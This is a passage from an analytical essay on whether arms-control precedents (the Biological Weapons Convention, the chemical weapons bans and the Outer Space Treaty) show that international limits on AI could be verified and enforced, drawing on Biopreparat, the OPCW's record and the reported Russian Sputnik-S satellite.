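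American agencies disagreed about what this meant. The U.S. State Department's *Intelligence Assessment*, a secret document from about March 1980 since published in the department's historical records, gives both views. The interagency committee on weapons saw a "high probability" that the site still had an active weapons programme. The State Department dissented. It accepted that the accident had involved biological weapons stocks but found too little evidence that the site was currently producing them. Even after an accident that killed dozens of people, outsiders could establish that something was wrong at one building but not that there was a national programme.

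Stronger proof came only with evidence from inside the city. *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979* (1994) mapped where the victims had lived and worked. Most had been in a narrow zone running from the military site to the city's southern edge, and livestock had died farther along the same line. The line matched the direction of the wind shortly before the outbreak. According to Scientific American's *Time to Worry about Anthrax Again*, local pathologists had also saved autopsy samples, which disproved the story about meat.

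By then defectors had exposed the wider programme. Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defected to Britain in 1989, and Ken Alibek defected to the United States in 1992. That year President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the Soviet Union had broken the convention and ordered the work to end. Russian officials under Vladimir Putin have gone back to saying that the programme was purely defensive.

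Other secret programmes also came to light outside the convention's own procedures. UN inspectors found Iraq's after the country's defeat in 1991, including about 6,000 litres of anthrax spores. South Africa's emerged during the transition from apartheid. Violations of an unverifiable norm can therefore still be discovered, since a programme with thousands of staff is likely to produce a defector or an accident over twenty years. But a leader deciding whether to start one may expect to have left office before that happens.

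### Opposite lessons for AI

Campaigners for the Global Call for AI Red Lines, a 2025 appeal for governments to agree on things that AI must never do, defended it by citing the Biological Weapons Convention as evidence that hostile powers could cooperate even at the height of the Cold War. A reader objected online that the convention was a bad example because the Soviet Union had broken it on a huge scale. One of the campaigners replied that they knew about the problem, which was why their text also called for verification and enforcement, and offered to look into adding a caveat. The convention does show that rivals can sign a ban, but the reader's point was that other states could learn almost nothing about Soviet conduct from the Soviet signature.

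Wasil and colleagues reach the more common conclusion, that "verification mechanisms are essential", after comparing the convention with four other arrangements for dual-use technologies, including those for nuclear and chemical weapons. They blame the convention's failure to catch Biopreparat on its lack of verification and its reliance on self-reporting. This is a fair explanation of why nobody caught the Soviet Union sooner, but a less convincing one of why it cheated, given the date of that decision.

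Their other cases also show that inspections are not enough. An Iranian opposition group, not inspectors, exposed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002. Russia stopped allowing inspections under New START when relations with the United States collapsed. The International Atomic Energy Agency can report a violation to the Security Council but cannot punish one. In the inequality, inspections raise *p*, the chance of detection, but do little to raise *c*, the penalty other states then impose.

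The most thorough attempt to avoid the convention's mistake is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that believes superintelligent AI built with current methods would probably kill everyone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the parties will not trust one another. The United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and monitors those above 10²². Nobody could keep more than 16 top-end AI chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025), or their equivalent, outside a monitored site. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips.

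Limiting AI training by counting operations works only if training methods do not improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. Their two thresholds are a factor of 100 apart, so at that rate a model that requires a banned training run today could be produced by an unmonitored run in a little over four years. They therefore also propose banning much research into better AI methods, and checking compliance through intelligence gathering, whistleblowers and interviews with researchers. This part of the plan is closer to the biological case, because a few people with a forbidden idea are much harder to find than a building full of chips. Biopreparat also suggests that whistleblowers can take a long time to appear when the state controls scientists' careers and their ability to leave the country.

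### How much did the convention achieve?

Defenders of the convention can point to a good record outside the Soviet Union. No state now claims to have biological weapons. Cross and Carus (2025), in *Is a biological weapons arms race on the horizon*, count only about two dozen countries with such programmes since 1900, and never more than ten at once. Most of these programmes had fewer than 100 staff and never produced an effective weapon. The US government accuses Russia and North Korea of having offensive programmes and has concerns about Iran and China. Even if all four have them, the number is low by historical standards.

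The treaty probably deserves only a small part of the credit for the decline in bioweapons programmes. NTI says it has "driven the dismantling of more than 20 offensive bioweapons programs" since its ratification, which is hard to reconcile with Cross and Carus's count of only about two dozen programmes since 1900. The American and other Western programmes had ended by 1970, before the treaty took effect in 1975, and those of Rhodesia, South Africa and Iraq ended largely because the regimes fell or changed. The number of programmes peaked at ten in the late 1970s, just after the convention took effect.

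Cross and Carus think that states mostly avoided biological weapons because they are of little use, and that states readily sign bans on weapons they do not want. Lewis (2026), in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, similarly describes biological weapons as "easy to create, but hard to use", since they are unpredictable and may infect the attacker. Lewis goes too far in suggesting that only a couple of small groups have ever used them, since Japan did so in China during the Second World War. But that was the only large-scale use, which supports the general point that few armies have found these weapons worth having.

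The norm may still have had some effect, for two reasons. First, Cross and Carus say that intelligence services are largely incapable of finding small covert programmes, so the pair's low count could be too low, and the apparent lack of interest may partly be good concealment. Second, states tried to hide these programmes, which suggests that they expected consequences if exposed. Zilinskas reports that the Soviet programme was more secret than the nuclear one because it was about to become illegal. Secrecy also makes a weapon less useful, because a government gains no prestige or deterrence from a weapon it cannot admit to having, and its army will find it hard to plan and train with it. The norm may therefore have reduced *g* even when nobody could detect a breach.

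That effect would be weaker for AI. A secret model that finds flaws in an enemy's networks or speeds up weapons research is useful even if no one else knows about it. Lewis's contrast is also reversed, since the most advanced AI models are expensive to create but easy to use. If states held back from biological weapons mainly because the weapons were useless, the precedent gives little support to norms against AI systems that armies and companies want, and more to norms against uses that few governments want anyway.

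Biopreparat complicates even this argument, because the weapons' limited usefulness did not stop the Soviet Union from developing them. Ovchinnikov seems to have wanted funds and influence for his field, and some colleagues said he had no interest in the weapons themselves. Cross and Carus find scientific advisers promoting programmes in several other countries too, often with only a vague idea of how anyone would use the results. These cases qualify Maas's lesson that expert networks can bring about arms control, because experts can also persuade a government that it needs a weapon, particularly if they will receive the money to develop it.

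### Can AI be verified?

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) gives the most detailed case for optimism. It reviews three kinds of nuclear agreement: those against the spread of weapons, those limiting American and Soviet or Russian arsenals, and test bans. The strongest verification system of each kind has had no known major failure, though each faced at most a few known attempts at serious cheating. Weaker early systems did fail. Inspectors in Iraq concentrated on the sites the government had declared, and Iraq came close to building a bomb at undeclared sites. Governments then strengthened the rules.

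Baker's optimism about AI chips depends on engineers developing affordable ways to check what a chip has done without revealing the user's data or software, and on states setting up a limited inspection system early so that they can expand it later. Baker considers training on thousands of specialised chips, and assumes that ordinary chips cannot be used to evade the rules.

The need to protect secrets hinders arms control generally. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that arms control is rare because access that reassures a rival also shows it weaknesses to exploit in a later war. A state may therefore refuse inspections even when it does not intend to cheat. *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026) applies their account to AI.

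Daley uses the 1963 test-ban talks to illustrate the problem. Seismologists could not always tell an underground nuclear test from an earthquake, so the United States wanted seven on-site inspections a year. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three. The numbers reflected how each government weighed uncertainty against the risk of spying, not a technical calculation. The negotiators limited the treaty signed that year to what they could check, leaving out underground tests because those needed intrusive inspections. In 1971, the negotiators of the Biological Weapons Convention instead kept a complete ban and gave up checking it.

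For AI, Daley imagines the United States and China agreeing to declare every training run above a certain size, so that neither takes the other by surprise. Better tools for analysing chip records would make cheating easier to spot, but would reveal more about how each side builds its models. Restricting the records to prevent this would leave more doubt about compliance, which domestic opponents of the deal could use to demand more access. Daley also warns that a country that expects a lasting advantage from being first has little reason to accept monitoring.

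Attempts to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention ran into the same conflict. In the 1990s the Pentagon feared that inspections would expose secrets at its biodefence laboratories, and the Commerce Department feared the same for drug companies. Germany and Japan had similar worries about their industries, while China, Pakistan and Russia opposed nearly all on-site inspections. In 1998 the Clinton administration proposed weaker rules to break the deadlock. The Bush administration rejected the resulting scheme in 2001 as too weak to catch cheats, and the talks collapsed. A working group has been discussing verification again since 2022, but in February 2026 the Lieber Institute thought it unlikely to produce recommendations before the 2027 review conference, partly because of Russian obstruction.

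In *Trust, but P(verify)*, Panda and McKeon (2026) think the main obstacles to nuclear verification were political, and they expect the same for AI. They still want technical work to begin now, so that methods are ready if governments become willing to use them. They also warn people who write about AI against confusing two tasks: checking that a civilian industry is not secretly making weapons, and checking that a rival military is keeping to agreed limits.

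The biological talks support them only in part. Samore describes plenty of political resistance, but also the practical problem that a small team in an ordinary building can quickly make a large quantity of some agents. Training a leading AI model on thousands of chips is easier to detect than that, so politics may well be the larger obstacle there. A ban on research into better algorithms would face the practical problem too, even if states were willing to let inspectors in.

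## Military value and visibility: the chemical weapons norm and the Outer Space Treaty

Most armies found biological weapons of little use, and nobody could reliably inspect for them, so it is hard to tell from their history whether low military value or the lack of inspection mattered more. The bans on chemical weapons and on nuclear weapons in orbit help separate these two factors. Poison gas has some value in battle, and governments first banned its use without inspections, then later banned its possession with inspections. The ban on nuclear weapons in orbit has held for almost sixty years, as far as anyone knows, although no state has a right to look inside another's satellite.

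Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, compare attempts at arms control from ancient Hindu rules against poisoned arrows to New START. They argue that states want control when a weapon's "horribleness" outweighs its military value. Horribleness covers the suffering a weapon causes, its indiscriminate effects and its danger to stability. Control is feasible when the rule is clear, armies can obey it in battle, rivals can see whether others obey, and few countries need to agree. Military value matters most, and whether an agreement is legally binding hardly matters. States broke binding treaties in both world wars, yet an informal group has limited exports that could be used to make chemical and biological weapons since 1985.

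Their main illustration is the contrast between nuclear and chemical weapons. Nuclear weapons are far more horrible, but the nuclear powers keep them because they offer something no other weapon can. Nearly every state has renounced chemical weapons, whose military value is modest but real, since the mere threat of gas forces soldiers to wear masks that make it harder to see, breathe and shoot accurately.

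Military value seems to explain which weapons states keep better than it explains which ones they use. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, while several have used gas.

### Gas in two world wars

A declaration agreed at The Hague in 1899 banned projectiles designed to spread poison gas. On 22 April 1915, near Ypres in Belgium, German soldiers opened 5,730 canisters by hand and let the wind carry 170 tons of chlorine towards the French and British lines. Germany argued that the declaration covered only projectiles. Both sides were soon firing gas shells anyway. Gas killed about 90,000 people in the war, less than 1% of the dead.

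The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned all use of chemical and bacteriological weapons in war. It provided for no inspections and let states keep making and storing gas. Many governments reserved the right to use gas against an enemy that used it first. The United States signed the protocol but did not ratify it until 1975.

All the major powers had gas in the Second World War, but they barely used it against one another. Japan used it in China, which had none. Germany murdered people with gas in the Holocaust but did not use it against armies that could reply in kind. Scharre and Lamberth think the protocol helped by giving everyone the same clear line, but that the decisive change was that by 1939 governments had come to expect gas to bring retaliation without winning the war. Britain planned to use gas against occupied ports if Germany invaded, but not on the beaches, where explosives would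 work better.

In 1915 nobody knew how useful gas would be. Germany also feared that France would field gas first, and mistaken American newspaper reports of a French gas shell may have fed that fear. The gain from a breach, *g* in the earlier inequality, looked large because generals were guessing at both the weapon's value and their enemy's plans. Military AI today is closer to gas in 1915 than to gas in 1939, because armies are still learning what it can do and can see little of what their rivals have.

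Once war begins, restraint depends heavily on fear of retaliation. Lamberth and Scharre's *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* cites a study by the political scientist James Morrow of 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991. Morrow found that unilateral restraint was rare and that violations of the laws of war by one side almost always led to violations by the other. A threat to retaliate in kind works only if the victim notices the breach. Soldiers notice a chlorine attack, which is why the Geneva Protocol could work without inspectors. The Protocol is therefore a precedent for a norm without formal verification, but not for an unverifiable norm.

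### When the victim could not reply

Visibility did not protect people who could not retaliate. Italy dropped mustard gas on Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936, although both countries had joined the protocol. Iraq used mustard gas and nerve agents in its war with Iran in the 1980s. Scharre and Lamberth write that both sides used chemical weapons extensively, but the evidence against Iran is much weaker. United Nations investigators confirmed chemical attacks on Iranian soldiers as early as 1984, and the Security Council imposed no penalty on Iraq. The chance of detection, *p*, was close to one, but the penalty that others imposed, *c*, was close to zero.

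The political scientist Richard Price doubts that either usefulness or cruelty fully explains why states singled out gas. High explosives also kill slowly and painfully. In *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1997), he traces the stigma partly to an old association of poison with treachery and partly to historical accident. The delegates of 1899 banned gas shells before armies had any useful ones, and later diplomats could build on their declaration. On this account, a weak early rule can matter even if states break it, because people then treat the breach as a scandal. For years Iraq denied using gas, which suggests it thought an admission would do it some harm.

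Price's argument is probably the best historical case for a statement like the one Biden and Xi made in Lima, because an unenforced statement could become the basis for a stronger rule. But 94 years passed between the Hague declaration and a ban with inspectors, and much of the revulsion that led to the ban came from gas attacks the declaration had failed to prevent.

### What inspectors changed

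The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 bans developing, making, keeping and using chemical weapons. Members must declare their stocks and destroy them under observation by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), whose inspectors also visit civilian chemical plants. Scharre and Lamberth put the share of declared stocks destroyed at 99% in 2022. The United States destroyed the last of its stocks in July 2023, which completed the destruction of all declared stocks, some 72,000 tonnes.

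The Geneva Protocol could not have brought about disarmament. Each side's stockpile deterred the other from using gas, so a government that destroyed its own had to trust that its rivals were doing the same. Inspectors under the later Chemical Weapons Convention made that trust less necessary. The superpowers were already willing to disarm by then because they had largely lost interest in gas.

Inspectors have been much less successful with weapons that states did not declare. In September 2017 the OPCW confirmed that Russia had destroyed its declared arsenal. Less than six months later, somebody poisoned a former Russian spy in the English city of Salisbury with a Novichok, a type of nerve agent developed in the Soviet Union. Britain blamed Russia, which denied it. Syria joined the convention in 2013, under threat of American air strikes, after a nerve gas attack near Damascus had killed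 hundreds of people. It gave up the stocks it declared, but its forces later carried out further chemical attacks.

The accusations over Ukraine are harder to settle. In May 2024 the United States accused Russia of using chloropicrin, a choking agent from the First World War, and of using riot control agents as weapons. Russia denied this. That November the OPCW reported finding CS, a tear gas, in samples from the Ukrainian front, but did not say who had used it. The convention allows police to use tear gas on rioters but forbids armies to use it as a weapon.

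The convention also lets any member demand an inspection of a suspicious site at short notice, but no member did so in the convention's first 25 years. A right to inspect raises *p* only if governments are willing to use it, and accusing a powerful state is politically risky.

### Nuclear weapons in orbit

Article IV of the Outer Space Treaty forbids states from putting nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction in orbit, installing them on the Moon or other celestial bodies, or stationing them in space in any other way. It also bans military bases, weapons tests and manoeuvres on the Moon. It allows conventional weapons in orbit, and missiles that pass through space on the way to a target on Earth.

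The treaty's inspection rights are strongest on the Moon, where states may visit one another's installations on a reciprocal basis and with notice, but there have been no installations to inspect. Lamberth and Scharre say that states must also let others view space launches, but Article X only obliges them to consider requests to observe the flight of space objects. The treaty gives no such right to inspect satellites. Cotterell (2026) points out in *Is Russia about to launch a nuclear weapon into orbit?* that no international instrument, including this treaty, sets out a procedure for checking whether a satellite carries a nuclear weapon.

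Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) argue in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* that verification was hardly an issue for the Outer Space Treaty because space is transparent. Other states can track launches and orbits, but they can't see what a satellite contains. The paper's other explanation for the treaty's success, that few people in 1967 thought orbital weapons would be effective, is more convincing. Missiles in silos and submarines could already reach any target, while a bomb in orbit would pass over its target only at certain times.

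Using such a weapon against satellites would also have harmed its owner. In 1962 the United States exploded a nuclear device about 400 kilometres above the Pacific in a test called Starfish Prime. Cotterell reports that 24 satellites were already in orbit or went up within weeks of the test, and that the explosion damaged at least a third of them.

The treaty also allowed what the superpowers did want. In November 1967, weeks after the treaty took effect, Robert McNamara announced that the Soviet Union seemed to be developing a nuclear missile that would travel partway around the Earth in orbit before coming down. He said this would not break the treaty, because the warhead would not complete an orbit.

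### Sputnik-S

In 2024 the United States alleged that Russia was developing a nuclear-armed satellite to destroy other satellites. Russia denied it. That April, Russia vetoed a Security Council resolution, drafted by the United States and Japan, that would have reaffirmed the ban in Article IV.

In November 2026, the US Defense Intelligence Agency reported that Russia was developing such a satellite (David, 2026, *Russia is developing a nuclear space weapon, US intelligence report finds*). Three days later, German media reported that Western intelligence services believed Russia would launch it before the end of the year. The satellite, Sputnik-S, had supposedly stood fully built near Moscow for several years and could go into orbit within 60 days.

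Jeffrey Lewis (2026) cautions in *Russia May launch Sputnik-S in December* that the German stories do not preserve the analysts' own expressions of probability. The stories say that Russia "could" launch, that the services assume it intends to, and that it apparently plans to. Cook (2026) reports in *Is Russia about to launch a nuclear armed satellite?* that German officials would neither confirm nor deny the reports. The Russian embassy in Berlin called them propaganda. Cole (2026) reports in *What Happens if Russia Detonates a Nuclear Weapon In Space?* that Pavel Podvig, an expert on Russian nuclear weapons, does not think there is evidence that Russia is putting anything nuclear in orbit.

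Even if the intelligence is right, a satellite in a warehouse does not breach Article IV, which bans placing such a weapon in orbit but not building one. Russia would break the treaty when it launched the satellite. Other states would see the launch but might be unable to prove what the rocket carried, and Russia could go on denying that it was a weapon. American analysts were in much the same position after the anthrax outbreak at Sverdlovsk.

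The weapon's military value has probably grown since 1967. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Taking LEO Off the Board* (2026) explains that Soviet and then Russian planners have included destroying American satellites in their plans for nuclear war. About 15,800 working satellites now orbit the Earth. No country could shoot down thousands of them one at a time, but a nuclear explosion might disable many at once. If Russia launches Sputnik-S, the most likely explanation is that *g* became large enough.

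Verification may still improve. Cotterell describes a joint report in which three think tanks judge that checking satellites for nuclear weapons is feasible, though challenging. The options include inspections before launch and joint experiments in detecting a warhead in orbit. The United States, China and Russia have recently agreed to hold talks on nuclear risk, where they could discuss verification.

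AI writers who cite the Outer Space Treaty tend to emphasise that rivals signed it. Verity Harding, a former head of public policy at DeepMind, offers it as a model in *AI Needs You* (2024) because the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to it during their race to the Moon. A 2020 report on verifiable claims in AI development, by Miles Brundage and colleagues, lists it among the successes of arms control. Like the biological convention, the treaty shows that rivals can sign a ban. But for decades neither side had much reason to break its central promise, so its record is weak evidence that states would keep a similar promise on AI when tempted to break it.

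### Does every successful ban have a substitute?

Emery-Xu and colleagues turn this doubt into a general objection. They find no clear case in which major powers gave up developing a powerful weapon that had no ready substitute. Biological weapons fit the pattern, because the states that renounced them had nuclear weapons instead. The 1972 treaty limiting defences against ballistic missiles also fits, since the United States withdrew once such defences began to look workable.

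The original ban on nuclear weapons in orbit also fits this pattern, because missiles on Earth were a substitute. Sputnik-S would be a harder test, because it is much less clear what else could disable thousands of satellites at once. Conventional weapons are already spreading in space. CSE, a group that campaigns to protect the space environment, says the United States has confirmed placing offensive weapons in orbit. Article IV of the Outer Space Treaty permits this if they are not weapons of mass destruction.

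Emery-Xu and colleagues list the Chemical Weapons Convention as an example of international verification but do not test their objection against it. The objection fits the history of chemical weapons fairly well. The great powers could do what gas did with explosives and nuclear weapons, and generally do it better. Iraq and Syria had fewer alternatives, and they used gas. But the convention does count against the related claim that great powers do not accept invasive monitoring. The United States and Russia both let international inspectors watch them destroy their arsenals, though monitoring is easier to accept for a weapon that a state no longer wants.

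The vagueness of the term "ready substitute" weakens the objection. Most weapons do something that another weapon could also do, so a sceptic can usually find a substitute after a ban has succeeded. The objection is also about developing weapons, so it does not rule out norms against using them.

How much this matters for AI depends on what a norm forbids. A government that stopped building advanced AI could not get the same research, planning and code nearly as fast by other means, so the precedents give very little encouragement for a norm against building it. The officers and leaders who now decide whether to launch nuclear weapons, however, are an obvious substitute for AI in that role. Autonomous drones are an intermediate case. A remote pilot can replace the software until the enemy jams the radio link. Both armies in Ukraine have therefore flown drones on long fibre-optic cables, which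 keep a human in control but limit the drone's range.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also argue that retaliation deters a breach only if the victim can still retaliate afterwards. An army attacked with gas could respond with gas a few months later, as Britain did in 1915. But one secret breach of a limit on advanced AI might give a state such a lead that its rivals could never retaliate.

### With nothing to count

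Arms control has historically relied on tests, quantities or use that outsiders could see. Dumbacher (2025), in *The Path of Most Resistance*, an article for Perry World House, doubts that this approach will work for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most kinds of mental work. Such AI would be an information technology rather than an explosive weapon, and a bystander could not see anyone using it. Dumbacher therefore thinks norms and regulation are more likely than treaties with numerical limits. Chips are a partial exception because states could count them.

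Dumbacher bases this forecast on how states have handled other information technologies. Worries about cyberwarfare led to UN expert groups, which recommended non-binding limits and confidence-building measures. Automation has been part of weapons since the Second World War, and no international agreement restricts it. Dumbacher concludes that states have governed such technologies through informal arrangements at best. That goes too far, because the International Telecommunication Union, one of Dumbacher's own examples, has binding rules on the use of radio frequencies. Those rules have an advantage most AI norms lack, since a country can detect interference with its signals and interfere in return.

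Softer norms are more likely, but they may not work, and Dumbacher describes the record on cyberattacks as weak. Scharre and Lamberth suggest making AI norms easier to check by changing what they forbid. States worried about swarms of autonomous drones could ban all small armed drones, whatever software they run. Cold War treaties similarly limited whole classes of missile instead of only those with nuclear warheads. States could also agree on how uncrewed ships must behave near other vessels, since any nearby crew could observe that behavior.

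A broader ban is harder to agree on because states must also give up weapons they did not object to. Broadening a ban also does not help with every norm. Scharre and Lamberth expect that a rival could not see whether a state was complying with limits on AI in nuclear command and control, such as the one in the Biden–Xi statement.
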